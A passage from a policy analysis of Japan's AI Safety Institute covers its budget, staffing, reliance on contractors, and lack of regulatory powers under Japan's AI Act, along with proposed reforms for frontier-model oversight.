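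Better pay may not be enough, however. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the British institute has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. According to the Cabinet Office, it also has privileged access to leading AI models and priority access to computing power. That access may matter more to a good researcher than salary.

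### The budget

The government's budget figures for J-AISI come from supplementary budgets, the extra spending that parliament approves partway through a fiscal year. In its comparison with other countries, the Cabinet Office puts J-AISI's budget at 380 million yen from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, without a breakdown. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget provided 8.8 billion yen, about 23 times as much.

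The 8.8 billion yen is for strengthening J-AISI, though others do much of the work it funds. It pays for methods for checking Japanese-language output, guidelines and tools for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and studies on how to test advanced models before release, as a step towards a dedicated test facility. AIST is under contract to do the part of the work on the safety of robots that operate alongside people. Some of the money can go towards J-AISI's own organisation, because strengthening it is part of a robotics project that METI planned in January 2026.

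J-AISI's regular annual budget is much harder to find. For fiscal 2025, the Cabinet Office listed about 600 million yen for AI safety across the government and called J-AISI the central body, but gave no amount for it. For fiscal 2026, the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* lists 1.1 billion yen for AI governance, including about 800 million yen for the education ministry's research on transparent and reliable generative AI and about 100 million yen for studies under Japan's AI Act. That leaves roughly 200 million yen for everything else, and J-AISI is not named in any item. METI's operating grant to IPA probably covers J-AISI's regular costs, since these totals exclude AI spending that the government cannot separate from larger sums.

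The Cabinet Office tried to get regular funding for J-AISI's work. Its fiscal 2026 budget request included a new item, apparently of 680 million yen, for J-AISI and related bodies to help make AI agents secure. The item is not in the final overview, but the supplementary budget includes similar work. The government seems to have brought the work forward by paying for it with one-off funding.

Britain has also increased its institute's funding, with the government announcing another £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The table lists this amount alongside the Cabinet Office's figures and J-AISI's more recent count of American staff.

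| Institute | Staff | Staff target | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 31 (April 2026) | 60 in fiscal 2026, 100 by fiscal 2028; Takaichi asked for 200 | 380 million yen (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget); 8.8 billion yen (fiscal 2025 supplementary budget) |
| Britain | More than 200, including 90 specialists (September 2025) | 300 | £100 million at the start, or about 20 billion yen; another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
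| United States | About 30 (2024); about 60 (J-AISI's report of March 2026) | 80 | $10 million in fiscal 2024, or about 1.5 billion yen |

The comparison is rough because the sums cover different periods and kinds of work, but 8.8 billion yen is nearly six times the American centre's budget for fiscal 2024. By that standard, J-AISI is no longer poorly funded. The staffing gap is harder to close. Murakami's slides of October 2024 list about 100 staff at the British institute, so it roughly doubled in a year, while J-AISI stayed at about 30.

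### From the Cabinet Office to a contractor

A project that METI planned in January 2026 gets its money from a Cabinet Office programme for putting research results into use. The Cabinet Office planned to transfer its supplementary money for J-AISI to METI on 30 January. METI then pays IPA an operating grant, which J-AISI, as part of IPA, uses to commission work from companies. The money probably has to go through METI because the Cabinet Office is not one of IPA's competent ministries.

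The project has two parts, one on guides and tools for AI agents and the other on benchmarks. By March 2027, J-AISI is supposed to have produced a guide, a tool for testing the particular risks of new systems, three data sets and a program for running evaluations. It is also supposed to design a scheme for certifying AI systems. METI hopes this will lead companies to invest more in AI.

Companies do much of J-AISI's practical work. If J-AISI wants to check whether chatbots leak personal information, one contractor can write hundreds of questions with reference answers, and another can write the software that runs them on a chatbot and scores the replies. J-AISI's staff decide what to order and whether the result is good enough to publish.

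Hiring contractors is a sensible way for about 30 people to spend a lot of money in little more than a year. But J-AISI needs some skilled testers of its own to judge what it buys, and the contractors keep much of the experience. J-AISI may also have to pay for new test questions when a new kind of model makes the old ones out of date.

### Why one-off money doesn't buy permanent staff

The government could easily afford more researchers for J-AISI for the first year, but paying them after the supplementary budget runs out is a problem. If IPA hired 30 more at 15 million yen each per year, they would cost 450 million yen a year. That is more than J-AISI's whole supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, but only about 5% of the one for fiscal 2025.

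But a permanent employee needs a salary every year, and nobody can promise IPA that the next supplementary budget will include J-AISI. If it didn't, IPA would have to find the 450 million yen in its regular grant, taking it from work such as cybersecurity, or let the researchers go. It is safer for IPA's managers to use fixed-term contracts, secondments and outside companies. Good researchers with other offers may not want a job that depends on next year's budget, even at a higher salary.

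Most of this difficulty comes from how the government funds J-AISI, and would exist under another host too. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office recognised that J-AISI needed stable funding over the medium to long term, and it was considering joint supervision of IPA as one way to provide this.

The budget for fiscal 2027 could help sooner. METI planned to ask for 7.7 trillion yen, including costs it would normally leave for a supplementary budget, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026). Takaichi wants to end the government's reliance on supplementary budgets. J-AISI's share of the request is unclear. If its money moves into the regular budget, IPA will know at the start of the year what it can spend, but it will still need some assurance of funding in later years before it can safely hire permanent staff.

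## Why the institute advises but does not regulate

J-AISI has no legal power over companies. If it publishes a guide to testing chatbots, a company can ignore it without breaking the law. With more staff and steadier funding, J-AISI could test more AI models, but it still could not make a developer hand one over.

### What J-AISI can and cannot do

Most of J-AISI's work helps others make decisions. It has written guides to evaluation, red teaming, data quality, the role of chief AI officer and responding to AI incidents. It publishes testing tools and collects information about flaws in AI systems. It has advised on the ISO/IEC 42000 series, a family of international AI standards, and helped turn one of them into a Japanese national standard. It also leads work on joint testing in the international network of AI safety institutes. The Cabinet Office described these activities in April 2026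 and suggested that J-AISI could also write guidance for AI systems to read.

J-AISI lacks a regulator's powers to demand to see a model before its release, order the developer to change it, and fine the developer for refusing. It can test a model that is already on sale, much as any customer could. But a serious test often requires access to an unreleased model, a version with the safety filters switched off, or the company's records of how it trained the model, and J-AISI can examine these only with the developer's consent.

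If J-AISI found that a chatbot on sale in Japan would explain how to break into a power company's network, it could tell the developer, alert the National Cybersecurity Office and cover the problem in its next guide. But the developer could disagree and leave the chatbot unchanged.

### Access by agreement

J-AISI therefore has to ask companies to cooperate. The clearest example is the memorandum of cooperation it signed with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Prime Minister Takaichi. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, the two sides work together on evaluation methods and benchmarks and exchange views on where the technology is going. The summary does not mention testing before release, which the American centre's agreements covered.

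The Cabinet Office's April plan would expand J-AISI's work. J-AISI would check whether people could dangerously misuse new products from companies that have signed memoranda, starting with language models and moving on to AI agents and robots. It would first build a test environment, and by about fiscal 2028 it would be evaluating whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright. The plan relies on companies signing memoranda and then cooperating.

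Companies have reasons to do so. At the October meeting, Takaichi thanked Anthropic for working with J-AISI on safety and for its help with the government's use of AI and with start-ups. She also said she hoped for more investment, such as a development base in Japan. A government that might become a large customer has some influence even without legal power, but it may be slow to press a developer whose investment it is trying to attract.

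Developers may also be franker with testers who cannot punish them. An engineer could show J-AISI a half-finished safeguard and ask for help, which would be riskier with a regulator. But J-AISI relies on consent, and developers with something to hide are the most likely to refuse testing.

### Who holds the powers under the AI Act

Japan's AI Act gives its powers to the state, and those powers are weak. Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, effectively applies to companies directly, and none carries a penalty, as One Asia Lawyers Group points out. Article 7 calls on businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local policy.

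Under Article 13, the state draws up guidelines for developing and using AI properly. The AI Strategy Headquarters adopted them on 19 December 2025. In an earlier outline, the Cabinet Office listed principles such as safety, fairness, transparency and privacy, and asked developers and business users to set up their own AI governance. The Cabinet Office also expected J-AISI to evaluate AI models based on these guidelines and the AI Guidelines for Business, so J-AISI has to turn general principles into tests. To test fairness, for example, it might check whether a recruitment tool gives different scores to two applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

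Under Article 16, the state collects information on how people develop and use AI, and analyses cases in which someone has used it improperly and harmed other people's rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The Act provides no penalty to enforce such measures, although the phrase sounds broad.

J-AISI provides technical support. The Cabinet Office wants it to share what it knows about deepfakes, intellectual property infringement, and biased treatment in education and hiring, and how to counter them. If the government investigated an app that made fake nude pictures of real people, J-AISI could explain why the app's filter failed and what would work better. The government could then advise the company to fix the filter.

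The company could ignore the advice or decline to answer questions. The Cabinet Office's working group said that some companies did not cooperate with investigations under Article 16, but it did not name the companies or the investigations.

Ministries can still act under other laws. In its 2025 proposals for AI legislation, the government's AI study group left essential services to the laws that already govern each industry. For example, the health ministry can deal with an unsafe medical device that contains AI without using the AI Act. The regulatory gap is largest for general-purpose models, which have no industry law of their own.

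### The AI Guidelines for Business

J-AISI comes closest to making rules in its work on the AI Guidelines for Business, the voluntary code that METI and MIC issue. It helped draft the code and shares the secretariat role with METI. A secretariat has no vote, but it usually writes the papers that experts discuss and turns their comments into the next draft. It can therefore shape the result by choosing what to include before anyone else sees the text.

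The current version of the code dates from 31 March 2026, and a group of experts is now revising the part on AI risks. According to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), the group held three meetings between August and October, moving from a list of risks to a way of classifying them and then to basic principles. IPA published the minutes of the third meeting on 17 November. The secretariat's papers for all three meetings remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much of the classification came from the experts rather than the secretariat.

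This matters even though the code is voluntary. One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies not to assume they can do nothing just because the AI Act has no penalties, since the guidelines set the standards of conduct that businesses follow in practice. A large customer could also write the guidelines into a contract, and J-AISI is supposed to base its evaluations on them. A risk that the experts leave off the list may therefore get less attention from businesses, their customers and J-AISI.

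J-AISI's director, Murakami, also took part in the work that led to the AI Act, which has no penalties. The minutes of a February 2025 meeting, the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), list her as deputy chair of the AI study group. The group recommended that the state issue guidelines, investigate, and give guidance and advice, which is close to what parliament enacted in Articles 13 and 16. Murakami was one member among many, and the record does not show what she argued for.

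### Does the host explain the role?

J-AISI's place in IPA looks like an obvious reason for its lack of power. The argument would go like this:

1. J-AISI probably has no legal personality, so any legal power it used would have to belong to IPA.
2. IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, and can carry out only the tasks that parliament gives it.
3. No law gives IPA the power to demand AI models, order changes to them or penalise their developers.
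4. So J-AISI has no such power, because it is part of IPA.

The premises look sound, and they show that J-AISI lacks these powers, but not that being housed in IPA is the cause. The third premise describes what parliament has left out of the law, and parliament could add it without moving J-AISI.

IPA's own work supports this objection. The agency already runs Japan's national IT examinations under statute, so the law can give official duties to an agency of this kind. Exams are an imperfect comparison, though, because people choose to sit them, whereas a regulator would need to examine a model even if its developer objected.

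Japan's drug reviewer, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, is a closer match. It is also an incorporated administrative agency. It reviews new drugs and inspects the factories that make them. A company must go through its review to sell a new drug in Japan, but the health minister makes the final decision, relying on the agency's work.

The British institute sits inside a ministry and is much larger than J-AISI, but it has no power to compel companies either. Developers let it test their models by agreement. Likewise, moving J-AISI into a ministry would not make it a regulator unless parliament also changed the law.

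J-AISI opened 15 months before parliament passed the AI Act, and the Act gave nobody the power to order a developer to change a model. J-AISI would therefore have lacked that power even if the government had put it in the Cabinet Office from the start.

Being housed in IPA does make a smaller difference, because Article 16 gives its powers to the state. A team inside a ministry could run an investigation itself, while J-AISI can only help with one. The institute's role may also explain why it was placed in IPA. In 2024 the government wanted a body to study evaluation and write guides, which suited a technical agency. If it had wanted an enforcer, it would probably have started with a law and might have chosen a different host.

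### A larger role, still undefined

The government has been trying to give J-AISI's findings more influence. In its April plan, the Cabinet Office wanted J-AISI to give technical help in drafting both voluntary codes (soft law) and binding legislation (hard law) where regulation was needed. It presented this as a Japanese model that borrows from several countries. Companies and public bodies would build benchmarks together, companies would use them to assess themselves, and the government could run its own evaluations and base policy on the results.

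The second AI Basic Plan, from July, includes the same idea. The draft that the Cabinet Office put to the AI Strategy Headquarters calls for a system that connects evaluation results to rules, guidelines and the way ministries work. J-AISI would be central to the state's technical evaluation of AI, including the guardrails that limit what a model will do, and would assess how capable models are in cybersecurity. The Cabinet Office would set up the system with MIC, METI and other ministries. The draft does not explain what a ministry would have to do after a bad result.

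The review of the AI Act could change J-AISI's position more. When the Cabinet Office's working group first met in October, members thought Article 16 worked in some areas but not in others, 日本時事新聞 reports, and one suggested it might be time to make some disclosures compulsory. Another issue was that Article 16 deals with harm that has already happened, so it is unclear whether the government can ask for a report when harm is only likely. Members also noted that industry laws mostly cover the use of AI, so nothing covers a model while its developer is building and testing it.

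In its outline of 18 November, the working group rejects regulating AI development and use in general. It concentrates on very capable models that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with biological or other weapons, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. Providers of such models would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The law would also cover foreign providers if enough people in Japan used their services.

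Under the proposal, the government would first recommend that a provider with weak safeguards improve them, then order it to do so if it ignored the recommendation, and penalize it only if it still refused, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Chinese site IT Home on 29 November. The safeguards would include making models refuse to explain how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and preventing them from breaking into other companies' servers. A provider could also face a penalty for failing to report.

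J-AISI's part in these plans is still unclear. The outline would expand its role, but describes its work only as evaluating the safety of AI models and the like. Jiji Press and Kyodo reported on the government's plans at the end of the month without mentioning J-AISI. The bill might give it the power to demand a model, require it to advise the government, or only formally mention its existing work. Murakami is not one of the working group's seven members, although the Cabinet Office listed her in April as a member of the expert panel above it.

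J-AISI could help fill two gaps in the outline. One is how to decide which models the law covers. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶. At the October meeting, someone argued that the amount of computing needed would fall over time, so Japan should also measure what models can do. If the government agrees, someone will have to measure this, and the results could decide whether the law applies to a company.

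The other gap is how to judge whether a provider's safeguards are good enough. Before the government recommends changes, it needs to know whether a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, even when someone rewords the question 50 times. Testing for this is ordinary red teaming, and J-AISI already writes guides on it. J-AISI could supply the evidence while a minister signs the recommendation or the order, much as the drug agency and the health minister divide their work.

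Developers disagree about how far the law should go. Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It also wanted a single evaluation to count in several countries, which could make a J-AISI test more useful to a company, or unnecessary if another institute had already tested the model. Google asked that developers have no duties before release, and that they be required to report incidents only in cases such as those where AI had actually caused serious harm in Japan. Under Google's approach, J-AISI would still need a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

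Penalties could also change how companies treat J-AISI, even if it never gets any power of its own. An engineer who knows that a bad test result could lead to an order may be less willing to show J-AISI an unfinished safeguard. But a company would find it harder to refuse a request from J-AISI if the government could then make that request compulsory.
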